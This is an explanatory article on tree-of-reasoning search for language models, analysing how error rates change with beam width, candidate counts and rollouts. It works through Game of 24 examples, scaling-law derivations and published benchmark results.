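# Search breadth in tree-of-reasoning methods: how error rates scale and whether the extra compute pays

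## What is tree-of-reasoning search, and what does its breadth mean?

Tree-of-reasoning search is a family of methods for solving problems with a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A search program asks the model for several possible next steps, rates the resulting partial solutions, and uses further computation on the promising ones, rather than accepting the first line of reasoning the model writes. The partial solutions form a tree in which the problem statement is the root, each reasoning step leads from one node to the next, and finished answers are the leaves. The best-known version, Tree of Thoughts, dates from May 2023. Two older procedures, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, can also search the tree, with different rules for choosing where to look next.

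Each of these methods has at least one setting that controls its breadth, the number of alternatives it explores, and a larger setting requires more computation. The practical question is how much the extra computation lowers the error rate, the share of test problems whose final answer is wrong (one minus accuracy).

### One chain, or many

The simplest alternative to a tree is a chain of thought, a single sequence of written reasoning steps that ends in an answer. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a process in which the model takes a problem *x*, writes steps *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, sampling each one based on *x* and all the earlier steps, and then writes the answer *y*. Because each step becomes input to the next, a bad step affects the ones after it.

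In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might start with 4 + 9 = 13. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which no sequence of operations can turn into 24, so all the work that follows is wasted. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes a chain as a greedy search along one path, in which an error near the top carries through to the leaf. A model can notice the dead end and start again within the same chain, and models trained to reason at length often do, but plain chain-of-thought prompting has no mechanism that makes this happen.

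The remedy that takes the least compute is majority voting, or self-consistency, which samples several complete solutions independently and returns the most common answer. It works when correct chains of reasoning reach the same answer and mistaken ones reach different answers. Yao and colleagues point out that it explores no alternatives within a chain, and that counting makes sense only when the set of possible answers is small enough for answers to coincide. Voting can't choose among twenty different essays, for example, because each appears only once.

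Best-of-N also samples N complete solutions independently, but it returns the one a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a separately trained model, a measure of the reasoning model's confidence, or the reasoning model itself under a different prompt (self-evaluation). A process reward model (PRM) is a trained scorer that rates each reasoning step, not only the final answer.

Both baselines can fail because no sample was right, or because a right one was there and the method passed it over. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, separate these as coverage and aggregation quality. The usual measure of coverage is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right; pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Suppose five chains answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 18, and the truth is 15. Under pass@5 the problem counts as solved.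 Majority voting gets it wrong. The selection gap is the difference between pass@N and the accuracy of the answers the method actually chooses, so that over a whole test set

$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{pass@}N) + \text{selection gap}.$$

If 80 out of 100 problems have a right answer among the N samples, and the method picks a right one for 65, the error rate is 35%. Twenty points of that come from problems where every sample was wrong, and fifteen from problems where the method picked a wrong answer although a right one was available. Adding samples to the pool can only reduce the first kind of error, but it may well increase the second.

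Yao and colleagues report "best of *k*" figures for their baselines, which count a puzzle as solved if any of *k* samples is right. This metric is pass@k, and computing it requires an answer key. The name "best of *k*" is easily confused with best-of-N, which has to choose a sample without an answer key.

### The Tree of Thoughts loop

Tree of Thoughts chooses among partial solutions instead of waiting for finished ones. Someone first has to decide how to divide the problem into steps, which Yao and colleagues call thoughts. A thought should be small enough for the model to write several different and promising versions, and big enough for a scorer to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently. In their three test tasks, a thought was a line of arithmetic, a word or two of a crossword, or a short plan for a piece of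 writing.

The model then proposes *k* candidates for the next step from each state (the problem plus the steps so far). It can write them as *k* separate samples, which suits long steps that will differ anyway, or as one list in a single call. Yao and colleagues used a list for the Game of 24, reasoning that a model that has just written one short step will avoid repeating it. Sharon is warier of lists because models tuned to human preferences tend to converge on a few high-probability lines of reasoning, and a list can vary less in meaning than separate samples. These positions are compatible, since a list can discourage verbatim repeats without producing different ideas.

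The next step is scoring, which the model does itself in the original method. It can value each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It bases the label on a few quick trials of what could follow and on common sense. For example, if the goal is to make 24, then 5, 5 and 14 add up to it, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The model can also compare several states side by side and vote for the best, which suits tasks such as writing prose, where an absolute grade is hard to give. Sharon notes that voting orders the states within one comparison but doesn't value them on a common scale, so it cannot rank states that come from different parents.

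The last part of the method is a rule for choosing which states to extend. In the breadth-first version, the program pools the candidates from all surviving states, keeps the *b* with the highest scores, and repeats for a fixed number of rounds. It then writes out an answer from the best final state. The depth-first version follows the highest-rated candidate until it reaches a full solution or a state whose score falls to a set threshold. It then drops that branch, backs up to the parent and tries the next candidate.

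The two versions differ in whether they can recover from a scoring mistake. Depth-first search can return to a sibling it passed over earlier. The breadth-first version permanently discards any state that misses the cut, even if it was the only one that led to a solution. Because the pruned branch never becomes a finished solution, the loss lowers pass@N among the finished solutions and can be mistaken for poor coverage, although the scorer caused it. Classical search programs can sometimes prove that an abandoned branch held nothing better. Sharon found no basis for such a proof in the language-model systems surveyed, since none of them computes its ratings from an explicit model of the problem's rules.

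### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

In older terminology the breadth-first version is a beam search, and Sharon classifies it as one. Beam search over steps starts from the problem statement, extends every partial solution it holds by one step in several ways, scores all the extensions together, and keeps the top few. The number it keeps is the beam width. Zhang and colleagues write one round as

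$$\mathcal{F}_{t+1} = \mathcal{S}\Big(\bigcup_{s \in \mathcal{F}_t} \mathcal{E}(s)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of partial solutions after round *t*, $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the set of extensions of *s*, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the selection. Text generators have long used beam search over tokens, with the probability of the text as the score; over reasoning steps, the score should instead track whether the steps lead to a right answer. Even at width 1 this differs from a chain of thought, because the program still picks the best of several candidates at every step. At larger widths all branches compete for the same places, and the descendants of one early step can take every one of them.

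Monte Carlo tree search, which entered computer Go in 2006, has no fixed width. It grows the tree gradually and stores a visit count and an average value for each node. Each pass, called a rollout, has four phases. *Selection* moves down from the root, choosing at each node the child with the best combination of past value and novelty. A common formula for this is $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where *Q* is the child's average value, *n* is its visit count, *N* is its parent's visit count, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. *Expansion* adds one or more new steps, written by the language model, where selection stopped. *Simulation* estimates the new node's value, traditionally by playing on to the end and checking the outcome, though many language-model versions use a scorer instead. *Backpropagation* uses the result to update the count and average of every node on the path back to the root.

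A bad early rating is easier to recover from in Monte Carlo tree search than in beam search. The neglected branch stays in the tree, and its novelty bonus grows as its siblings collect visits, so the search may return to it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, argue that the method therefore suits reasoning tasks where the scorer is noisy or can judge only finished answers, because it averages scores over many passes. Those averages are informative only after enough passes.

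### A Game of 24 puzzle by hand

The method's released code, *tree of thought llm* (Yao, 2023), runs the Game of 24 search in four rounds: three for arithmetic steps and one to write the result as a single equation. For the arithmetic steps, the scoring prompt contains only the numbers still unused, and the model answers "sure", "likely" or "impossible". (The article uses "maybe" instead of "likely".) The program draws three verdicts per scoring request and adds their weights, which are 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". The example here again starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It uses the code's weights and counting rules, but the proposals and verdicts are invented, with four proposals per call.

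| First step | Numbers left | Verdicts | Score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |

The examples in the scoring prompt use "likely" for numbers that are about the right size but have not made 24 in a couple of tries. The set 5, 10, 13 fits that description but cannot make 24. The weights also differ sharply, so one mistaken "sure" would raise that row's score from 3 to 22, well above that of a state that can reach 24 but was rated "likely" three times.

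With a beam width of 1, the program keeps only 4, 4, 10. The model proposes 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), 4 + 4 = 8 (leaving 8 and 10), 4 × 4 = 16 (leaving 10 and 16) and 10 + 4 = 14 (leaving 4 and 14). The scorer rates only the pair 4, 6 as "sure". In the third round, that pair gives 10, 2, 24 or 1.5, and the program keeps 24. In the fourth call, the model writes (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the scorer checks this with a separate prompt.

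With a width of 2, the state 6, 9, 13 also survives the first round. Its proposals are 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4 and 6), 9 − 6 = 3 (leaving 3 and 13), 13 − 6 = 7 (leaving 7 and 9) and 6 + 9 = 15 (leaving 13 and 15). The pair 4, 6 has now appeared twice, and because the code stores each score under the text of its prompt, scoring the eight candidates takes only seven requests. The two copies of 4, 6 then take both places in the beam. In the third round the model makes the same four proposals from each copy, and in the fourth it writes the same product twice with the factors in a different order.

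| Round | Generation calls, width 1 | Scoring requests, width 1 | Generation calls, width 2 | Scoring requests, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 7 | 17 |

Generation calls follow the formula 1 + 3*b* for beam width *b*, provided the first round yields at least *b* candidates. That makes 16 calls at the width of 5 that Yao and colleagues chose for this game. The number of scoring requests has no such formula because it depends on how many proposals the model lists and how many of them are duplicates. In this puzzle, doubling the width raised generation calls by three-quarters and scoring requests by less than a third, but after the second round the extra place in the beam held only a duplicate. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates as one of the field's open problems. It is easy in a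 game with four numbers, but no reliable test exists for whether two differently worded paragraphs of a proof amount to the same position.

Keeping a second state would have helped if the scorer had been worse. Suppose it had wrongly rated 5, 10, 13 "sure" three times and correctly rated 4, 4, 10 "sure" only twice. A search of width 1 would have followed the dead end to a wrong answer, while a search of width 2 would also have kept 4, 4, 10, which can still lead to a solution.

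### What "breadth" counts

Several numbers in that small example could be called its breadth: two states kept, four proposals per call, and eight candidates in a round. Papers differ in which number they report and which letter they use for it. Yao and colleagues write *k* for the candidates proposed from each state and *b* for the states kept. Sharon reverses these letters, using *k* for the nodes kept across a layer and *b* for the successors of a single node. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses *b* for the candidates generated at each step. "We set *b* = 5" can therefore mean that a search keeps five states or that it generates five candidates, depending on the paper.

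| Measure of breadth | What it counts | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width | Partial solutions kept after each round | Nearly doubles the generation calls |
| Candidates per step | Continuations proposed from each state | Up to twice as many states to score; no extra generation calls if the model writes them as one list |
| Successors kept per node | Continuations that survive under each parent | Multiplies the tree again at every level |
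| Complete solutions (N) | Independent chains | Doubles the chains to write |
| Trees | Separate searches on the same problem | Doubles the searches, though not always the votes |
| Rollouts | Passes of Monte Carlo tree search | Doubles the passes; the tree may grow deeper instead of wider |

The difference between keeping a few nodes per layer and keeping a few per parent is the largest of these, and the easiest to miss. According to Sharon, the number of nodes grows linearly with depth in the first case and exponentially in the second. A search four steps deep that keeps three nodes in each layer retains 12 in all, while one that keeps three under every parent retains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. Doubling the breadth to six raises these totals to 24 and 1,554, so the first search retains twice as many nodes and the second almost thirteen times as many.

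*Forest-of-Thought* (Bi, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures breadth in trees for its own method and in leaf nodes kept per layer, from 2 to 32, for the Tree of Thoughts runs it compares against. Its method runs several reasoning trees on the same problem and combines their results. A tree that yields valid output at every level is called an activated subtree and votes on the final answer, while a tree that fails at some level stops early and does not vote. The majority answer is chosen unless the activated subtrees disagree too much, in which case a language model compares their reasoning and picks one. Sixteen trees are not equivalent to sixteen leaves, and going from eight trees to sixteen adds eight votes only if every new tree produces valid output at every level.

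The number of rollouts is an even less direct measure of width. Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts with a depth of 8 to 20 for mathematics, and 16 to 64 rollouts with 5 to 50 samples for code, with each setting chosen separately. A hundred rollouts can produce a wide, shallow tree or a few long branches, depending on the exploration constant and on how many steps each expansion adds. In some of the systems they cover, each node is a complete solution and each child node is a rewrite of its parent. A rollout in these systems produces another complete draft, much like an extra sample in best-of-N, but the draft starts from an earlier one and can inherit its mistakes.

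## How should error fall with breadth in theory?

The easiest case to calculate is best-of-N with a perfect final check. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *N* fail with probability

$$1 - \text{pass@}N = (1-p)^N.$$

If a proof checker or a complete answer key can identify a right answer whenever there is one, the selection gap is zero and the error rate is the chance that every attempt is wrong. With *p* = 0.2, the error rate is 80% for one attempt, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. Each further attempt removes a fifth of the remaining failures, so the error rate falls exponentially.

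### Why a whole test set improves more slowly

Problems in a test set differ in *p*, so their average failure rate does not follow the curve for the average *p*. Suppose half the problems have *p* = 0.5 and the other half *p* = 0.01. The average *p* is 0.255, for which the formula predicts 5% failures after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because the model has solved nearly all of the easy half and hardly any of the hard half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread in difficulty raises the failure rate above the curve for the average *p*, because (1 − *p*)^*N* is convex in *p*.

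With a smooth spread of difficulty the shape of the curve changes too. If *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

so doubling the attempts only about halves the failures. Each problem still follows its own exponential, but the average follows a power law. More generally, suppose the density of success rates near zero behaves like $a\,p^{\beta-1}$, where a small β means many very hard problems. At large *N* only the problems with small *p* still contribute failures, and for them (1 − *p*)^*N* is close to $e^{-Np}$. Substituting *u* = *Np* then gives

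$$1-\text{pass@}N \;\approx\; a\int_0^\infty p^{\beta-1}e^{-Np}\,dp \;=\; a\,\Gamma(\beta)\,N^{-\beta},$$

where Γ(β) is a constant. Halving the failures takes 2^(1/β) times as many attempts: twice as many at β = 1, four times at β = 0.5 and about ten times at β = 0.3. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) both give short versions of this derivation. The second also covers the opposite case, in which very hard problems are so rare that the failure rate falls faster than any power law.

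The derivation solved a puzzle left by earlier work on repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues (2024) had found power laws when they gave models many attempts at mathematics problems, although the formula for a single problem is exponential. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data, in which Pythia models had attempted 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They found that each problem's curve was exponential and the average was a power law. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law, the distribution of success rates across problems must follow a power law near zero. In a second dataset, repeated attempts to jailbreak one Llama 3 model succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget. There was therefore no tail of nearly impossible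 prompts, and the failure rate fell faster than a power law, which is consistent with the theory.

Error on a finite test set cannot follow a power law forever. With enough attempts, the remaining failures are on the hardest solvable problem, where error falls exponentially, and on any problems with *p* = 0, which more attempts never solve. Bay and Yearick show that coverage converges to one minus the share of problems with *p* = 0, which makes that share the error floor even with a perfect checker.

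Training can change the exponent. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, shows this in an exactly solvable model, a linear predictor whose targets are noisier for some inputs than for others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target lands within a small tolerance of the prediction. Averaging the failure probability raised to the power *N* over inputs again gives *N*^(−β), where β depends on how common the very noisy inputs are. An undertrained predictor also gets the average target wrong, which makes moderately noisy inputs hard too and adds a term *N*^(−γ). At large *N* the term that falls more slowly dominates, so the observed exponent is the smaller of β and γ. More training data raises γ until it exceeds β, after which further training may still lower the error curve but no longer steepens it. Levi therefore recommends putting compute into training while the exponent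 is still rising, and into more attempts once it has levelled off.

Levi tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by fine-tuning a small language model on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions from a larger model. As predicted, the failure curve steepened with more training examples and then stopped steepening. This result is modest support for the theory, which was derived for linear regression. The theory also assumes random targets and a fixed prediction, whereas in pass@N the language model's outputs are random and the answer is fixed. Levi argues that this difference changes constants but not exponents.

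### Voting converges to a floor

Most tasks have no perfect checker, and majority voting on them has a different kind of limit. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the right answer has the highest total probability, summed over all the reasoning paths by which the model could reach it. They proved a similar limit for weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to a scorer's rating. In that case, each path's probability is multiplied by its rating before summing.

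Convergence is exponentially fast in both cases. Let δ be the difference in probability between the model's most likely answer and the runner-up. Each sample moves the lead of the first over the second by +1, −1 or 0, and by δ on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent draws can stray from its mean, then limits the chance that the runner-up draws level after *N* votes to

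$$e^{-N\delta^2/2}.$$

Multiplying by the number of possible answers covers all the rivals at once. The expression falls to 1% after 58 votes if δ = 0.4 but takes 921 if δ = 0.1, so even an exponential decline can require hundreds of samples when the model produces two answers with nearly equal probability.

As samples are added, the vote converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers otherwise. Twenty samples contain a right answer with probability 99.9%, but the chance that the vote returns it starts at 30% with a single sample and tends to zero as more are added. The error rate for the whole test set therefore levels off at the share of problems like this one. Weighted voting can correct some of them. If the scorer gives paths to the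 right answer an average of 0.8 and paths to the popular wrong one 0.5, the weighted shares are 0.24 and 0.20, so the right answer wins. Wu and colleagues note informally that any scorer better than random should raise the accuracy that voting converges to. Their claim is about averages, and a scorer that is good overall can still score the wrong answer higher on a particular problem.

The limit depends on the distribution the samples come from, so getting past it requires changing that distribution. Wu and colleagues drew this conclusion and designed REBASE, a tree search that allocates more samples to partial solutions with high ratings.

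### A ten-step tree

A small example shows how much choosing among candidate steps can help. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and any wrong step makes the solution fail. A single chain succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so it errs 65% of the time. Now suppose the model writes *b* candidates for each step and a scorer keeps one, which is a beam width of 1 in the terms used earlier.

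With a perfect scorer, a step fails only if all *b* candidates are wrong, and the error rate is

$$1-\big(1-0.1^{\,b}\big)^{10}.$$

At *b* = 2 this is about 10%. Two whole chains with a perfect final check also take twenty steps to write, but both fail with probability 0.65² ≈ 42%. It would take six whole chains to beat the tree. The tree does better because it can combine a good third step from one candidate with a good fourth step from another, while a whole chain has to get all ten steps right. The advantage grows with length. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be exponential with an exact scorer: if each of *H* steps has an even chance of being right, getting a whole answer right takes about 2^*H* attempts, while choosing step by step takes about two attempts per step.

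Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive the same two expressions, 0.9¹⁰ for the chain and 1 − 0.1^*b* for the branching step, as special cases of a more general model. In their model, a chain can retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress, which reverses the comparison. Given twenty steps of writing and the same perfect knowledge of which steps failed, a single chain needs only ten successes in twenty tries, and it falls short less than once in a million runs. The tree with *b* = 2 also uses twenty steps over its ten rounds, but it errs 10% of the time. The tree's advantage in the toy example therefore depends on the chain being unable to notice a mistake and go back.

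Even with retries, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues find that branching can help when they fix compute instead of the number of steps. In a long chain, the compute needed to attend to all earlier tokens grows with the square of the length, so *b* shorter branches can contain about √*b* times as many tokens in total for the same compute. When steps are very hard, branching multiplies the chance of success on a task of *m* steps by about *b*^(*m*/2), but when steps are easy, a single chain finishes with less compute. The calculation leaves out most of the compute used for scoring.

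Perfect step scorers are rare, so suppose instead that the scorer picks a wrong step 5% of the time whenever the candidates include both right and wrong ones. A step now fails in two ways, with total probability

$$0.1^{\,b} + 0.05\,\big(1-0.9^{\,b}-0.1^{\,b}\big).$$

The first term, for groups with no right candidate, shrinks quickly as *b* grows. The second grows, because a larger group is more likely to be mixed, and the scorer can pick a wrong candidate from a mixed group. At *b* = 2 the two terms are 0.010 and 0.009. At *b* = 4 the first is nearly zero and the second is 0.017. Over ten steps, the error rate falls from about 17% at *b* = 2 to 14% at *b* = 3, then rises to 16% at *b* = 4, 25% at *b* = 8 and 34% at *b* = 16. With unlimited candidates, every group is mixed, each step fails 5% of the time, and the ten-step error rate tends to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

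That rise depends on holding the 5% fixed, which assumes that the scorer gets worse relative to chance as groups grow. A mixed pair has one right and one wrong candidate, so picking at random would fail half the time, ten times as often as the scorer. A mixed group of sixteen has only about two wrong candidates on average, so random picking would fail 12% of the time, or about two and a half times as often as the scorer. If the scorer instead picks each candidate with probability proportional to a weight, 19 for a right step and 1 for a wrong one, it still fails on 5% of mixed pairs. But in larger groups the right candidates together outweigh the wrong ones, and the error rate keeps falling, towards 6%.

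| Breadth *b* | *b* whole chains, perfect final check | Tree, perfect step scorer | Tree, wrong in 5% of mixed groups | Tree, weights of 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.1% | 16% | 8% |
| 8 | 3% | under 0.1% | 25% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 34% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 40% | 6% |

The last two columns describe scorers that are equally good at judging pairs, yet going from four candidates to sixteen helps one and hurts the other. Predicting the effect of breadth therefore requires knowing how the scorer's mistakes change as the group grows, as well as its accuracy on pairs. A noisy scorer also has more chances to overrate a candidate in a large group. Error has a floor above zero in both columns because a small failure rate per step accumulates over ten steps.

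Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a small flaw makes a step scorer useless for choosing among candidates. The scorer is exact but one step late, so its rating reflects everything up to the previous step and ignores the current one. All candidates for the current step then receive the same rating, and choosing among them is no better than sampling from the model. The late rating shows whether the previous step was a mistake, but only a method that can step back can use it. They build such a method, which deletes the latest step with a probability set by the ratings, and prove that for a broad class of scorer errors the damage does not grow with length.

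### Similar branches

All of these formulas treat attempts, or candidates for a step, as independent draws. Suppose that in the toy tree, half the time, the second candidate repeats the first. A step then fails with probability 0.055 instead of 0.01, and the error rate at *b* = 2 rises from 10% to 43% even with a perfect scorer. With those repeats, the tree no longer has an advantage over two independent chains.

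Statisticians discount correlated observations with a formula from survey sampling. If any two of *K* observations have correlation ρ, together they are worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured ρ between the correctness of sampled chains on GSM8K for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. By this formula 32 chains were worth between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, treating all the chains as independent draws with one common success rate predicts that a majority of 32 will be right on 100.0% of problems, and the measured figure was 81.9%. For Mistral-7B the same assumption predicts 20.6%, and the measured figure was 42.4%.

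These correlations arise across questions, because two chains on an easy question are usually both right and two on a hard one are usually both wrong. Each correlation summarises the mixed difficulty from the earlier calculation in one number. It doesn't show that the model keeps writing the same chain, since Yu and colleagues sampled the chains for each question independently. When they replaced the common success rate with a fitted spread of success rates, the predictions came within 1.5 percentage points of the measurements. Bay and Yearick use the same discount, but only to estimate a model's average accuracy from repeated attempts. They warn against applying it to the choice of an answer, which depends on how the answers cluster. *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to pass@k but describes it as crude there. Both reservations are sound, since two test sets can have the same ρ and very different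 numbers of nearly impossible problems.

Branches in a tree are dependent in a stronger sense, because they share their early steps and any mistakes in them. Even fully independent samples can explore too little. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), doubling the samples from 32 to 64 yielded no new proofs from a model that writes proofs for the checker Lean. Giving the model varied proof outlines to start from continued to yield new proofs at each budget, so some of the remaining theorems were within its reach. Variety does not guarantee better accuracy, though. When Yu and colleagues used eight different prompts, the correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test set, but the vote's accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes for the worse.

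### A guarantee for beam search

In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first guarantee of this kind for beam search. In their version, each step is a single token and *b* is the beam width. From every partial solution in the beam, the program samples the next token *n* times and uses the frequencies to estimate the model's probabilities. It scores each partial solution by the sum of its estimated log-probabilities and keeps the best *b*. It uses a separately trained scorer, the reward model, only to pick one of the finished answers.

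In some cases, plain beam search loses the right answer at least half the time unless the number of samples, *n*, exceeds *C*²/16, where *C* is the inverse of the lowest probability the model gives to any token of the right answer. If that token has a 2% chance, for example, *C* is 50. The result holds at any beam width between 2 and *n*/2. The search fails because a few rare tokens turn up in the samples by luck, so their probability is overestimated and partial solutions containing them displace the right one. Discarding tokens whose estimated frequency is below a threshold lowers the number of samples needed from the order of *C*² to roughly the order of *C*.

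The guarantee for the filtered version makes three assumptions:

- The reward model's mean squared error, over answers the model would write, is at most ε².
- Exactly one answer is best, and the reward model misjudges it by at most ε₀.
- At every length, the right partial solution is more probable than any rival of that length, by a margin of at least κ in average log-probability per token.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error rate for an answer of *L* tokens is then at most

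$$L\,e^{-n/(2CL^2)} \;+\; \frac{2C}{b}\,e^{-\kappa^2 n/(48C)} \;+\; \varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C},$$

where $\bar C$ is the inverse of the probability that the model writes the whole right answer in one attempt. The first term bounds the chance that the filter removes a right token, and the second the chance that the beam drops the right partial solution. The remaining terms are the reward model's contribution.

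Beam width appears only in the second term, as 1/*b*. Doubling it halves that term and does not change the others, whereas taking more samples per partial solution shrinks both search terms exponentially. Neither reduces the reward model's contribution, which acts as an error floor and can be large. If the right answer has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, $\bar C$ is about 38,000, and the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.003. He et al. prove that in some cases the dependence on ε and $\bar C$ cannot be improved.

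The comparison with best-of-N resembles the one in the toy tree. Known guarantees for best-of-N, which chooses among whole answers, need a number of samples that grows with $\bar C$, and so exponentially with length. For the search part of the error, filtered beam search needs a total number of samples that grows only polynomially with length, roughly as *bL*³*C* when the margin and target accuracy are fixed. But the constants are large. With *C* = 10 and κ = 0.5, the theorem applies only with at least about 5,750 samples per partial solution.

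The guarantee depends mainly on the third assumption, which implies that the right next token is always the model's most probable one, by a factor of at least $e^{\kappa t}$ at position *t*. This follows from comparing the right partial solution with one that differs only in its last token. A program with access to the model's exact probabilities could then find the answer without a beam, by taking the most probable token every time. He and colleagues need the search because they assume that the program can only sample. They also show that some such condition is necessary, by giving a case without it in which a beam of width 1 loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The guarantee therefore does not apply to hard problems, where the right step is often not the model's most probable one.

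The filter's threshold also depends on the probability of the right token, which is unknown in advance. A practical variant instead uses a fixed fraction of the highest observed frequency. In simulations with an artificial model, filtered beam search had its largest lead over the alternatives when a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time, and a smaller one at 30%. The theorem does not cover the step scorers that many tree-search systems use, because He and colleagues leave search guided by a process reward model to future work.

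## How much does measured error fall as branches are added?

Yao and colleagues reported the first measurements in the paper that introduced Tree of Thoughts. They tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard Game of 24 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if the output was an equation that used each number exactly once and equaled 24. The tree search solved 45% at a beam width of 1 and 74% at a width of 5, so the error rate fell from 55% to 26%.

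| Method (GPT-4, 100 puzzles) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 96% |
| One direct answer, no written steps | 93% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 91% |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times with feedback on whether it is right | 73% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 67% |
| Tree of Thoughts, beam width 1 | 55% |
| Best of 100 chains | 51% |
| Tree of Thoughts, beam width 5 | 26% |

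The "best of 100" rows are pass@100 figures. They are a fair comparison in this game because a few lines of code can check a finished equation without an answer key.

Most of the improvement over a single chain comes from moving to a tree of width 1, which lowers the error rate by 41 points. Widening the beam to 5 lowers it by another 29. Even at width 1, the search uses a scorer to select each move from several candidates. A single chain lacks this selection step, and Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of chains had already failed after the first move.

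The sampling baseline also shows how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. If a chain had the same 4% chance of solving each puzzle, 100 independent chains would all fail on fewer than 2% of puzzles, but they all failed on 51%.

With only 100 puzzles, each of these rates has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. Yao's rerun of the width-5 search with the released code solved 69%, and *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) lists 37% for plain Tree of Thoughts at width 1. Both figures are within that margin of the original rates, but the gap between the two widths is too large to be noise. Some of the gap may come from how successes are counted. A width-5 search can finish with five different equations, and counting it as a success if any of them is correct gives the wider search more attempts. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024)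 reports an average success rate alongside the overall one to correct for this.

Yao and colleagues' cost table lists the width-5 search at $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains and $0.13 for 100 direct answers. The tree search therefore cost about 1.6 times as much as the chains and had half their error rate. However, its listed token counts (5,500 generated and 1,400 prompt tokens) don't match its cost. At GPT-4's prices at the time ($0.06 per thousand generated tokens and $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens), they come to only $0.37, although the same prices reproduce the costs of both baselines to within a cent. A cost of $0.74 implies about 14,000 prompt tokens, so the table probably has a misplaced decimal point. The larger number is plausible because the program resends its instructions and worked examples with every request. If it is correct, prompt tokens account for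 more than half the cost.

### Widening a single tree

Bi and colleagues extended the curve for plain Tree of Thoughts by testing 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes per layer on the 95 Game of 24 puzzles left after they removed duplicates and unsolvable ones. Accuracy gains shrank as the tree widened, with no significant further improvement at 32 nodes. They attribute this to a reasoning bottleneck and to wasteful expansion.

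A simpler contributing cause may be that the model proposes too few first moves to fill a wide beam. In the paper's sample output, it proposes eight. If that is typical, a beam with room for 16 or 32 states has only about eight to keep after the first round, and a puzzle stays unsolved at any width if the model proposes none of its useful first moves.

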